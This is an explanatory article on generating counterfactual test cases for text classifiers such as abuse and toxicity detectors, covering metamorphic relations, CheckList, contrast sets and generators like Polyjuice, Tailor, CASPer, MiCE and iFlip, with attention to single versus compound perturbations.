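# Generating counterfactual test cases for text classifiers: single and compound perturbations

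## What a counterfactual test case is

A counterfactual test case is a text altered in a known way, together with a statement of how a classifier's output on the altered text should compare with its output on the original. A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as spam and not spam, or praise and complaint. Testers write counterfactual cases to find systematic errors that a classifier's overall accuracy does not show. They mainly use them to test abuse detectors, which flag hateful comments on online platforms, and toxicity detectors, which score how rude or harmful a comment is. Systematic errors in these detectors affect particular people. For example, a detector that reacts to a group's name alone will flag members of that group for mentioning themselves.

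### Scores, labels and held-out accuracy

Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 and turn it into a label by comparing it with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the classifier flags a comment that scores 0.83 but not one that scores 0.65. The operator picks the threshold, which for toxicity is usually between 0.5 and 0.7. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a moderation model that returns one overall flag, a flag for each category of harm, and a score for each category. In its guide *Moderation*, OpenAI advises developers to start from the overall flag, then use the categories and scores for logging, routing and human review.

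A tester can compare labels or scores, and the choice affects which changes the test detects. If the threshold is 0.7, an edit that moves a score from 0.69 to 0.71 changes the label even though the difference is almost meaningless, while a drop from 0.98 to 0.72 may point to a real weakness without changing the label.

Developers normally judge a classifier by setting aside some of their labelled texts before training and counting how many of these the trained classifier labels correctly. Because the held-out texts come from the same collection as the training texts, they have the same gaps. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where it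 does follow, in either the training or the test data. A model that has learned this coincidental pattern will score well on the test data even if it can't tell whether one sentence follows from the other.

Toxicity data have similar gaps. Training comments containing the word "gay" are toxic unusually often. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reports a model that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%.

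*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows how misleading held-out accuracy can be. It tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. On held-out reviews containing a negation, the models were right 91.5% and 93.9% of the time. On simple made-up sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. When neutral words separated the negation from the praise it cancelled, the failure rates were 74.0% and 30.2%. The switch from films to airlines does not explain these failures, because the models almost never failed on short airline sentences with plainly positive or negative adjectives and no negation (0.0% and 0.2%). Both models also failed more than 95% of the negation tests whose right answer was "neutral", but those results deserve less weight because the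 training data had only positive and negative labels.

### Seed, perturbation and expected relation

A counterfactual test case consists of an original text (the seed text), a defined change to it (the perturbation), and an expected relation between the classifier's outputs on the two versions. An example can use an invented nationality, the Norlanders, and assume that the platform's definition of abuse covers hostile claims about people because of their nationality.

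| Text | Perturbation | Right label | Expected relation to the seed's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norlanders are ruining this town | none (the seed) | abusive | |
| Norlanders are wrecking this town | paraphrase | abusive | same label |
| Norlanders are not ruining this town | negation | not abusive | different label, lower score |
| Potholes are ruining this town | change of target | not abusive | different label, lower score |

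The paraphrase is label-preserving, while the negation and the change of target are label-changing. A classifier fails a test case when its output breaks the expected relation and the test case is valid. A test case is valid if a careful reader applying the stated definition would give it the label the tester assigned.

Software engineers call the expected relation a metamorphic relation. The idea goes back to *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), which addressed programs whose output is hard to check. If a program reports the shortest distance between two points in a large network, confirming the answer may be impractical. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. The tester can therefore swap the endpoints, run the program again, and detect a bug if the two answers differ, without knowing the true distance.

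Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general form as an implication from an input relation to an output relation:

R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the classifier. For the paraphrase of the Norlander sentence, the relation is that if x₂ is x₁ with the verb replaced by a synonym, then f(x₂) = f(x₁). *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) points out that the output relation can also be a predictable change, which covers the negation and pothole examples.

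Metamorphic relations are attractive because testers can use them with large amounts of unlabelled text. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, stress that a metamorphic relation is a necessary condition of correctness, so a violation shows a fault even when nobody knows which output was right. Satisfying a relation doesn't show that a classifier is correct, since a detector that flags nothing satisfies every "same label" relation. A violation also doesn't show which of the two outputs is wrong. If a detector misses the seed about the Norlanders and correctly leaves the negated version unflagged, it violates the "different label" relation even though its output on the altered text is right.

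The relation can also be wrong. Zheng and colleagues illustrate synonym replacement with "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent". A classifier whose only labels are positive, neutral and negative should give both sentences the same label, but one that scores *how* positive a review is should score the second higher. Cho and colleagues give some idea of how often such mistakes occur. They ran about 560,000 tests on three large language models, using 36 relations from the literature, and found violations in 18% of tests on average. When they checked 937 violations by hand, only around 60% were real faults. If that share holds for the rest, the true failure rate was about 11%.

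### CheckList and contrast sets

Ribeiro and colleagues brought these ideas into language processing with CheckList, a method and software tool that sorts tests into three types.

A *minimum functionality test* is a batch of simple texts with known labels, usually generated from a template. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" yields "I didn't love the food" and hundreds of similar sentences, all negative. The test has no seed and makes no comparison, so it is strictly an ordinary labelled test with a narrow purpose. HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors, consists largely of such tests.

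An *invariance test* applies a label-preserving perturbation and expects the prediction to stay put. "Norlanders are wrecking this town" is one.

A *directional expectation test* applies a perturbation with a known effect. The tester may expect a particular label or only a direction of change. For example, adding "You are lame" to a complaint about an airline should not make its sentiment more positive, and adding "not" to the Norlander sentence should not make it more toxic.

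For the last two types, the tester has to specify how much the prediction must change to count as a failure. Ribeiro and colleagues recorded an invariance failure only if the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, and a directional failure only if the score moved in the wrong direction by more than 0.1. These criteria exclude trivial changes that cross the classification threshold, but they also ignore large changes that don't cross it.

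In late 2019, all three types of test exposed faults in Google's commercial sentiment service. It failed 76.4% of one set of negation tests, changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases when the testers changed the place named in a tweet, and became noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases when they added an insult. Microsoft's team spent about five hours with CheckList and found many bugs it hadn't known about, even though its own service had already been through many rounds of bug reports and fixes.

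Gardner and colleagues instead asked experts, mostly the people who had built a dataset, to take items from its test portion and make small, meaningful edits that typically change the correct label. The edited versions of one item form its contrast set. The experts worked without seeing any model's output, to avoid tailoring the edits to one model's quirks. Contrast consistency, the accompanying measure, counts a set as a success only if the classifier labels every member correctly, including the original. A detector that flags nothing therefore fails every set that contains a text it should flag. Consistency also falls as sets grow. A classifier with an independent 90% chance of labeling each text correctly would be consistent on 81% of pairs and 59% of sets of five, so figures for sets of different sizes are not comparable.

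BERT has long been superseded, but the study's result for film reviews still shows what the measure adds. BERT labelled 93.8% of the original test reviews correctly and 84.2% of the edited ones, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of the 488 pairs. People found the edited reviews about as easy as the originals. When the researchers tested one another on a sample, they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits.

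The figures also suggest how BERT failed. If the 93.8% accuracy also holds for the 488 originals, the error rates on originals (6.2%) and edits (15.8%) add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the share of pairs with at least one error (22.2%), so hardly any pair can have contained two errors. When a pair's correct labels are opposite, one right answer and one wrong answer mean that BERT gave both reviews the same label. In nearly every failed pair, then, the edit reversed the meaning for a human reader but did not change BERT's output.

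### Other things called counterfactual

Researchers use "counterfactual" for several different objects, and only some of them can serve as tests.

The label-changing edits in a contrast set alter the *true label*, which does not depend on any model's output. For example, "Norlanders are not ruining this town" is harmless however a detector classifies it. Developers also use such edits as extra training data.

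A *counterfactual explanation* is the input x′ closest to the original input x for which the *model's output* differs. For text, a generator searches for a small rewording that flips the label. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* for people facing automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model is right, and Wachter and colleagues compare such statements to reports of a person's beliefs, which may be false.

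An *adversarial example* is a slightly altered input that flips the model's output *and* that the model gets wrong. Wachter and colleagues called it "a counterfactual by a different name" because the same optimisation can find both. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that the concepts still differ. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits, for example, has counterfactual explanations but no adversarial examples, because the nearest image to a 3 that it classifies as a 9 really is a 9. These positions are compatible, since one is about search methods and the other about definitions. Testing needs Freiesleben's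 distinction, because whether the model is wrong depends on the true label, which the search doesn't use.

Suppose a two-label detector classifies the seed correctly and an edit flips its output. The new output is wrong exactly when the edit left the true label unchanged. An adversarial example is therefore a failed invariance test found by searching. A search for flipped outputs cannot find the opposite error, in which the true label changes but the output does not. A detector that still flags "Norlanders are not ruining this town" makes this error, as BERT did on the film reviews.

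Other edits change an *irrelevant feature* and should not affect the classifier's output. One example is replacing the Norlanders with the Sudlanders, another invented nationality. Garg and colleagues call a classifier counterfactually fair if no such swap moves its score by more than a set tolerance, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε. They exempt swaps that affect the correct label, such as the one between "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", because only "gay" is commonly used as an insult.

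In *NOMATTERXAI*, Nguyen, Michels and colleagues generate a related kind of edit called an alterfactual, which supports explanations such as "no matter which nationality the text mentions, the detector flags it". Their program replaces unimportant words with opposites and keeps a replacement only if the predicted label stays the same and its probability changes by no more than 0.05. Every alterfactual is therefore guaranteed to leave the label unchanged. To use the same swap as a test, the tester has to choose it before seeing the classifier's output.

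The literature does not distinguish edits that change a model's prediction from edits that change a text's correct label. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines a counterfactual by the model's changed prediction, yet its first group of methods is human editing to change a text's label, which includes contrast sets. The survey calls a counterfactual "valid" when the model gives it the desired label, whereas a tester calls a case valid when its label is right, whatever the model predicts.

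An altered sentence can be a good explanation of a classifier's output but a bad test of the classifier. Suppose a detector scores "Norlanders are ruining this town" at 0.91 and "Norlanders are changing this town" at 0.34. The altered sentence is an excellent explanation because replacing one word flips the label, which shows an auditor that the verb accounted for much of the score. It is nearly worthless as a test because some readers will take "changing" as a neutral remark and others as the same complaint in politer words. Freiesleben allows that an input may have no true label when even experts disagree about it, and without a true label there is no expected relation for the detector to violate.

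### Single and compound perturbations

A single perturbation changes one linguistic feature of the seed, however many words that takes, and a compound perturbation changes two or more at once. A test case's order is the number of different perturbations active in it. "Norlanders are not ruining this town" and "Potholes are ruining this town" are both of order one, and "Potholes are not ruining this town" is of order two. Contrast sets do not track order, because the experts edit until the meaning has changed. They rewrote one film review in four places, turning a "promising" premise into a "perfect" one and a failed connection with the audience into a deep one. That could count as a single change of sentiment or as four separate changes, so a tester who wants to reason from order has to decide beforehand what counts as a feature.

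The number of changes in a test case affects what its result means. If a detector fails when the only change to the seed is a negation, the tester can say that it mishandles that negation in that sentence. If it fails on a text with a negation and a new target, the cause might be the negation, the target, or the two together. Passes are weaker evidence than failures, and a detector that passes both single changes may still fail the combination. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can reveal a misplaced decision boundary but can never confirm a correct one. Ribeiro and colleagues say only that the models that passed their simple fairness checks were "not unfair enough to fail".

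## How generators alter text

Whether a test case is single or compound depends on how the generator produced its text. Fixed-change generators start from a defined change, such as negating the verb, and the tester then observes how the classifier responds. Fixed-output generators start from a target response, such as the label "not abusive", and search for any change that produces it. Given the seed "Norlanders are ruining this town", a fixed-change generator told to negate the verb returns "Norlanders are not ruining this town". A fixed-output generator might return "A few Norlanders once visited this town", which adds a quantifier and changes the verb and tense, although the tester specified none of these changes.

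Only fixed-change generators let the tester choose the order of a case. With a fixed-output generator, the tester can count the differences between the two texts afterwards, but the search has already selected those differences for their effect on one classifier.

### How researchers score generators

Most evaluations of generators come from research on counterfactual explanations. Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2024), in *CEval*, brought the usual measures together in one benchmark. The main one is the label flip rate, the share of altered texts that get a different label from their seeds:

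FR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(x′ᵢ)]

Here f is the classifier, x′ᵢ is the altered version of seed xᵢ, and the bracket is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 otherwise. Many papers call this rate "validity", which here refers only to the model's output.

Fidelity is how closely an altered text resembles its seed, by a stated measure. Papers on generators call it minimality or closeness. One measure is edit distance, the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. Another is the cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model computes to represent their meanings. A similarity of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction.

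For fluency, researchers mostly use perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model (usually GPT-2) predicts each word from the words before it:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁) )

The z's are the words of the text. A perplexity of 40 means that the model's average uncertainty about each word was equal to that of a choice among 40 equally likely words, so lower values indicate more predictable text.

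None of these measures counts linguistic features, so they can't be used to determine the order of a case. Adding "not" to the Norlander seed gives an edit distance of 1, and also replacing "Norlanders" with "potholes" gives 2. Putting the seed into the passive, "This town is being ruined by Norlanders", changes only one feature but gives a distance of 7.

### Fixing the change: templates and Polyjuice

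The simplest fixed-change generators are templates like CheckList's, with a list of words for each slot. For example, the template "{group} are {harmful verb} this town", with an optional "not" before the verb, yields 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 sentences from five groups and four verbs. The tester can take any of them as the seed and find the order of each of the other 39 by counting the slots where it differs from the seed.

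Text from real users seldom fits a template. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (Madaan, Bedathur and Saha, 2022) gives the example of a film comment that begins "Me and a group of friends rent horrible videos to laugh at them". The aim was to generate versions that mention a place. A word-substitution tool from CheckList had no slot for a place, so it replaced "horrible" with "youtube" or "music", which removed the negative word without adding a place.

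Polyjuice, a generator from 2021, instead learns its edits from examples. Its developers fine-tuned GPT-2 on pairs of original and edited sentences, with control codes that name the kind of edit. The user supplies a seed sentence and a code, and the model writes the altered sentence. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight codes: negation, quantifier, lexical, resemantic, insert, delete, restructure and shuffle. The user can also replace some words with a blank marker to show where the edit should go. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) blanked out words that refer to a group to compare Polyjuice with its own language-model method.

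Some codes define a change more narrowly than others. "Negation" covers one linguistic feature, whereas "resemantic" lets the model replace a phrase with one that has a different meaning. Two outputs coded "resemantic" can therefore differ from the seed in unrelated ways, so a tester who counts codes may underestimate the number of features that changed.

Polyjuice doesn't fix the label of its output either, so people still have to assign one, as *AutoCAD* (2022) notes. It also generates text without using the classifier under test. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) counts this against Polyjuice as a method of explanation, because the classifier is used only if someone filters the outputs with it afterwards. This is an advantage for testing, as it is with contrast sets. The training data are a more serious limit. *TIGTEC* (2023) points out that Polyjuice needs real pairs of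 original and edited texts, which don't exist for every classification problem.

### Tailor: a single edit and a chained one

*Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the short list of codes with a description of the sentence's structure. A separate program first marks who did what to whom, and where or when. In "In the operation room, the doctor comforted the athlete", the verb is "comforted", the agent (who acts) is "the doctor", the patient (who is acted on) is "the athlete", and the place is "in the operation room". Tailor then writes codes for the parts that may change. A verb's code gives its base form, voice and tense. The code for any other part gives its role and some keywords, and indicates whether those keywords are the complete text, only part of it, or left open.

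To put the sentence into the present tense, Tailor goes through four steps:

1. It cuts "comforted" out of the sentence, leaves a blank, and keeps the other words as fixed text.
2. It writes the verb's code: "comfort", active, past.
3. It changes "past" to "present" in the code.
4. A fine-tuned version of T5, a language model that turns one text into another, fills the blank to match the new code. The result is "In the operation room, the doctor comforts the athlete".

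Other operations make the verb passive, move the location to the end of the sentence, swap the agent and the patient, delete a part, or add one such as "because he was in pain".

A chained edit applies several operations to the codes before the model writes anything. One of Ross and colleagues' examples changes three parts of the same seed at once:

| Part of the seed | Operation on its code | New text |
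|---|---|---|
| In the operation room | role changes from place to time, and the new text must contain "in" | In the midst of the earthquake |
| the doctor | none (fixed text) | the doctor |
| comforted | tense changes from past to present | is comforting |
| the athlete | keywords change from complete to partial, so the model may add words | the athlete panicking |

The output, "In the midst of the earthquake, the doctor is comforting the athlete panicking", is a compound case of order three, and the tester knows this before seeing the text.

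The codes fix the kind of text that goes into each blank but often not its wording, so they did not specify an earthquake or a panicking athlete. Both examples specify the present tense, but the single edit has "comforts" and the chain has "is comforting". If a tester compares a chain with its single edits and the classifier fails only on the chain, the cause may be a word that none of the single edits contained. It is therefore safer to specify the complete wording wherever the codes allow it.

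Tailor also doesn't always make the requested change. After ordinary training, T5 would tend to write that the doctor comforted the athlete even when the codes specify the reverse, because that sentence is likelier. Ross and colleagues therefore trained the model on 223,000 correct examples and on 541,000 whose codes did not match the text, and penalised it for producing the mismatched texts. They then made random changes to the codes of 1,000 sentences. The output had the requested tense 80.3% of the time, the requested voice 81.6% of the time, and the requested roles 70.5% of the time. Without the mismatched examples, the figures were 70.2%, 76.1% and 60.3%. All of these are probably underestimates, because random codes can be impossible to satisfy, as they were for 14 of 98 passages the researchers checked by hand. Even so, a tester has to check that the output contains the requested change.

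Some combinations of changes fail more often than the individual changes in them. When asked to turn active sentences into passive ones, Tailor produced a usable sentence for 98 of 137 inputs (72%). When it also had to change the tense, it succeeded on 43 of 84 inputs (51%) for the present tense and all 30 for the past tense. The sets of sentences differed, so the comparison is rough. Tailor had no special training for these tasks, yet on five of nine combinations its output was closer to the reference sentences than the output of models trained on combined changes.

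Newer fixed-change generators give the instruction to a large language model. *FLUKE* (2025) uses such models to write minimal variations of a text, from spelling to dialect and style, and has people check them. Across six tasks, fluent changes, especially negation, affected the tested models more than corruptions such as flipped letters did, so generators that can write natural sentences are worth the extra effort. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, describes each test input by its content, style and perturbation features and has a language model write the text. It searches for failures, but only over features that the tester has declared, so every case comes with a list of what it should contain.

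### Steering with an attribute model: GYC and CASPer

Polyjuice and Tailor need training examples for their codes. Steering methods avoid this need by using an attribute model, which can be any program that scores how strongly a text shows some property, such as positive sentiment or the presence of a place name. The tester chooses the property, but the generator may change any part of the text in any way that produces that property. If the attribute model is the classifier under test, steering becomes a fixed-output method.

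The technique comes from *plug and play language models* (PPLM, 2019), which steer GPT-2 as it generates text. At each word, GPT-2 computes a hidden state, a list of numbers from which it derives the probability of every next word. PPLM adds a correction to the hidden state. To find the correction, it calculates the gradient of the attribute model's score, which shows how to change the correction to raise the score, and takes a small step in that direction. It repeats this about ten times. GPT-2 stays unchanged, so a new goal requires only a different attribute model.

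PPLM continues a prompt, whereas a test case has to start from a seed. *Generate Your Counterfactuals* (Madaan, Padhi and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with GYC, a system that first adjusts the hidden states until GPT-2 reproduces the seed, then steers from there toward the goal, with an extra term that rewards variety. In the paper's examples, the goal sometimes controls the edit only loosely. When the goal was to change the location in "My friend lives in beautiful London", GYC produced "My friend lives in majestic downtown Chicago", which also changes the adjective, and "My friend lives in gorgeous London", which changes only the adjective.

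GYC reconstructs long and complex texts poorly. For their own system, CASPer, Madaan, Bedathur and Saha therefore replaced GPT-2 with BART, a model that has already been trained to reproduce its input. BART's encoder turns the seed x into a numerical representation, and its decoder writes the text out again word by word. Without steering, the result is almost an exact copy. CASPer adds a correction to the decoder's hidden state at each word and adjusts the corrections in about 100 gradient steps to make the following loss as small as possible:

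L = −log p(a | y) + Σₜ D_KL( p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) ‖ p̄(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) )

In the first term, a is the goal, y is the altered text, and p(a | y) is the probability that the attribute model gives to the goal. The term is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. The second term keeps the text near the seed. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero only when they are identical. The second term sums the divergence between BART's next-word probabilities without the correction (p) and with it (p̄) over all positions t.

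The published formula has a minus sign before the divergence term. This must be a slip, because minimising the loss would then push the text away from the seed, and the term's stated purpose is to keep the content similar. Madaan, Padhi and colleagues write PPLM's objective as log-probability minus divergence, to be maximised. Reversing the signs to turn this into a loss puts a plus before the divergence.

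In principle, steering can produce compound cases by multiplying attribute probabilities. For two goals, the first term becomes

−log [ p(a₁ | y) · p(a₂ | y) ] = −log p(a₁ | y) − log p(a₂ | y)

so each goal adds its own term to the loss. The product is high only if both probabilities are. Two probabilities of 0.9 give 0.81, while 0.99 and 0.3 give about 0.30. To rule out a property, the generator uses 1 − p. Madaan, Bedathur and Saha explain this with a product review that should be about kitchens and electronics but not about anything electrical. Their experiments, however, steer toward one goal at a time, either positive sentiment or a place name, and so do all the samples in their appendix. They give no evidence of how well CASPer handles combinations.

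Even with one goal, CASPer often changes several features. When the goal was to add a place to the comment about horrible videos, one output began "Me have a group of lads in Brisbane and rent horrible videos". This adds the place, but it also changes "friends" to "lads" and makes the grammar worse. In another case where the goal concerned only the place, the seed's author finds a film appalling. The output drops this complaint and says that someone "is a French digital music producer" who posted a video praising a music school.

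The measurements agree with these examples. Madaan, Bedathur and Saha steered reviews from Yelp (restaurants and other businesses) and IMDB (films) from negative to positive, and compared CASPer with five other methods. They measured content preservation by the similarity of embeddings:

| Method | Content preserved, Yelp | Content preserved, IMDB | Perplexity, Yelp | Perplexity, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
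| Word filling with RoBERTa | 0.30 | 0.29 | 3.82 | 3.05 |
| CheckList | 0.32 | 0.30 | 3.79 | 3.12 |
| HotFlip (adversarial word swaps) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 3.95 | 3.69 |
| Polyjuice | 0.21 | 0.32 | 3.64 | 3.33 |
| PPLM | 0.06 | 0.05 | 3.54 | 3.35 |
| CASPer | 0.20 | 0.23 | 3.44 | 2.80 |

CASPer has the best perplexity on both datasets. The values are presumably logarithms because they are so low, and 3.44 would then correspond to an ordinary perplexity of about 31. But CASPer scores lower on content preservation than every method except PPLM, which is not designed to keep the seed's content. CASPer's outputs also share fewer word sequences with their seeds than any other method's except PPLM's. The authors count this as diversity, but for a tester it means that more of the seed has changed. The comparison does not include how often each method reached the goal.

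CASPer's outputs were more useful as training data. The researchers added place names to training reviews, gave each altered review the original's label, and retrained a simple sentiment classifier based on short word sequences. Its accuracy rose from 89.9% to 92.0% on Yelp, about a fifth fewer errors, and from 90.1% to 91.2% on IMDB, about a ninth fewer. They compared this only with training on the original reviews, so an equal number of CheckList or Polyjuice edits might have helped as much.

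### Fixing the output: MiCE, CREST and iFlip

Fixed-output generators search for counterfactual explanations. No generator can check every possible sentence to find the closest one that flips the label, so each method uses a shortcut.

MiCE and CREST are mask-and-refill editors, which remove selected words and have a language model fill the gaps. *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022) describes how MiCE works. It uses a T5 model fine-tuned on texts and their labels to fill gaps to suit a given label. For each new seed, MiCE uses the classifier's gradient to rank the words by how strongly they affect its prediction. It masks the top-ranked words, supplies the opposite label, and has T5 fill the gaps. If the classifier's label flips, MiCE tries again with fewer masked words, and if not, with more. This binary search approximates the smallest share of words that must be masked to flip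 the label, while a beam search keeps the candidates that flipped it most decisively.

CREST uses a separate model to pick which words to change. This model is trained to find the parts of a text that justify its label. CREST also checks the edited text with its own model rather than the classifier under test, so some of its edits don't change that classifier's prediction.

With a large language model, the simplest method is to ask for a minimal edit that would change the label. Because a single attempt often fails, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, built a loop around it, called iFlip:

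1. The classifier labels the seed, and the user chooses a different target label.
2. A language model edits the seed to fit the target label.
3. The classifier labels the edited text. If the label matches the target, the loop stops.
4. Otherwise the language model gets its last attempt back with feedback, edits the text again, and returns to step 3, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that mattered most to it, or the language model's critique of its own attempt. Wang, Wang and Feldhus tested iFlip with three open language models against a BERT classifier. It flipped 96% to 100% of labels on film reviews and 73% to 98% on news topics. Sentence pairs from SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, were harder. iFlip flipped 44% to 66% of those labels when it edited the first sentence and 54%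 to 83% when it edited the second. On average, its flip rate was 79% higher in relative terms than that of three earlier prompting methods, and similarity to the seed was 5% lower.

Repetition seems to matter more than feedback. With the smallest of the three language models, the loop flipped 96.4% of film reviews without feedback and 98.4% with the best kind. In edits to the first sentence of SNLI pairs, a list of randomly chosen "important" words gave a higher flip rate (67%) than any genuine feedback (at most 66%). Stopping at the first flip mattered because further rounds sometimes undid it.

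### Why searched edits mix several changes

A fixed-output generator is not restricted to changing one linguistic feature. Its distance measure counts words or compares meanings, so replacing two words that belong to different features adds no more distance than replacing two that belong to the same one. Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer illustrate a counterfactual with the review "The film has funny moments and talented actors, but it feels long". The edited version ends "yet feels a bit long". This small edit both changes the conjunction and softens the criticism.

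Most texts also contain several cues for their label. If a review calls a film "terrible" and "trash" and says that somebody "screwed up", the classifier may still label it negative until the generator has changed two or three of these phrases. MiCE masks more words when it hasn't yet flipped the label, so it tends to produce larger and more mixed edits when the classifier relies on several cues. iFlip has the added problem that edits from earlier rounds can remain in the final text even if they contributed nothing to the flip, because each round starts from the previous failed attempt.

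Language models make changes beyond those requested. Wang, Wang and Feldhus found that feedback about important words helped little, probably because the models also changed other words and often rephrased whole sentences. The problem was worst for news topics, where changing the label may require changing the subject. With one language model, a plain request for a minimal edit flipped 16% of the labels and kept a similarity of 0.86 to the seed. iFlip with all its feedback flipped 97.5%, but the similarity fell to 0.47, making the altered text more like a new article on another subject than a perturbation of the seed.

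### How the families compare

CEval compared fixed-output generators with experts and crowd workers on 488 film reviews. The experts' edits are the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues, and the crowd workers made similar edits to the same reviews. ChatGPT rated the text quality from 1 to 5.

| Source of the edits | Flip rate | Edit distance | Perplexity | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 100% | 38.5 | 62.1 | 2.77 |
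| GBDA (adversarial attack) | 97% | 46.1 | 84.1 | 2.30 |
| CREST | 71% | 70.5 | 44.7 | 2.27 |
| Llama 2 with a simple prompt | 70% | 73.9 | 41.3 | 3.14 |
| Experts | 81% | 29.3 | 56.2 | 2.96 |
| Crowd workers | 85% | 25.0 | 52.4 | 2.93 |

MiCE and GBDA had access to the classifier while editing, and they flipped nearly every label but reduced the quality of the text somewhat. Llama 2 produced well-written text but changed about twice as much of it as MiCE did, while people made the smallest edits. Llama 2 also failed to flip the label in 30% of cases.

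MiCE's perfect score doesn't show that it makes better test cases than people do, or how many of its edits reversed the meaning of a review. The people were trying to reverse the meaning of each review. If they succeeded, the pairs that didn't flip the classifier's prediction (19% of the experts' and 15% of the crowd's) reveal errors that a search for flips cannot find.

For the same reason, flip rates are a poor measure of fixed-change generators. If a tester asks for a paraphrase, a good classifier shouldn't flip. This affects how to read the results of *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem, 2025), which compared one generator from each of three families. A classifier labelled sentences from the US central bank as favouring tighter policy, looser policy or neither. PPLM stood in for GYC, which has no public implementation,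 and RELITC is a mask-and-refill editor. Each generator had five attempts per sentence.

| Generator | Reached the target label | Edit distance (relative to length) | Perplexity | Fluency rated by readers (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | 34% | 0.31 | 91.0 | 3.40 |
| PPLM | 51% | 0.69 | 37.0 | 2.86 |
| RELITC | 74% | 0.14 | 100.9 | 3.43 |

Polyjuice's 34% isn't a sign of poor test cases, because it takes no target label. On fluency, PPLM had by far the best perplexity but the worst ratings from readers, partly because it often stopped mid-sentence. Across all the texts, perplexity had almost no correlation with readers' ratings (−0.06). This weakens the case for CASPer, whose main advantage in its own evaluation was low perplexity. Texts with smaller edits got somewhat better ratings. Dobiczek and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o with a few example sentences. It reached the target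 label more often than the other three, but changed more of the text than RELITC.

Prompted models do less well outside English. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to flip labels in six languages. On pairs of sentences like those in SNLI, one 70-billion-parameter model flipped 51% of labels in English and 34% in Swahili. The most common error in all languages was copying the input. Writing the edit in English and translating it usually raised the flip rate, but lowered similarity to the seed by 15% on average. Translation is a poor remedy for testers because it rewords parts of the seed that the edit should leave unchanged.

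None of these comparisons measures control, which is how often a generator makes the requested change and no other. Templates guarantee control because they fix the rest of the text. Among the trained generators, Tailor comes closest, making about four in five of the requested tense changes. Users can specify the kind of edit with Polyjuice and a property of the resulting text with steering, but they specify neither when they only ask a generator to flip a label.

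Using a larger language model may not be enough to keep edits close to the seed text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models edit texts to flip the labels the models themselves had assigned. Each doubling in model size was associated with a flip rate about 12 percentage points higher, but size was only weakly correlated with how close the edits stayed to the seed (0.32, against 0.87 for the flip rate). The best models of 2026 are well ahead of these ten and can presumably flip labels more reliably still. When the researchers told the ten models to identify the decisive words first and then edit those, the edits became smaller but flipped fewer labels.

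## Isolating one linguistic change

Testers change one linguistic feature at a time so that a failure points to something in particular. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The altered text differs from its seed in one linguistic feature.
2. The tester knows how the classifier's outputs on the two texts should compare.
3. The outputs do not compare that way.
4. So the classifier mishandles that feature, at least in this text.

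Suppose a detector scores "Norlanders live in this town" at 0.62 and "Sudlanders live in this town" at 0.08. The sentences differ only in the nationality they name and neither is abusive, so the scores should be about equal. They aren't, so the detector mishandles the nationality.

Each premise can be false. If something else changed along with the nationality, that may have changed the score. If the altered text should get a different score, the detector may be right. Even the third premise, which seems purely observational, depends on how the tester measures the difference and whether the service would return the same scores on another day.

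### What counts as one change

Changing one feature can take many word edits, as the passive version of the Norlander seed showed. Replacing a single word can also change several features. For example, replacing "ruining" with "infesting" in "Norlanders are ruining this town" makes the tone harsher and adds a comparison with vermin.

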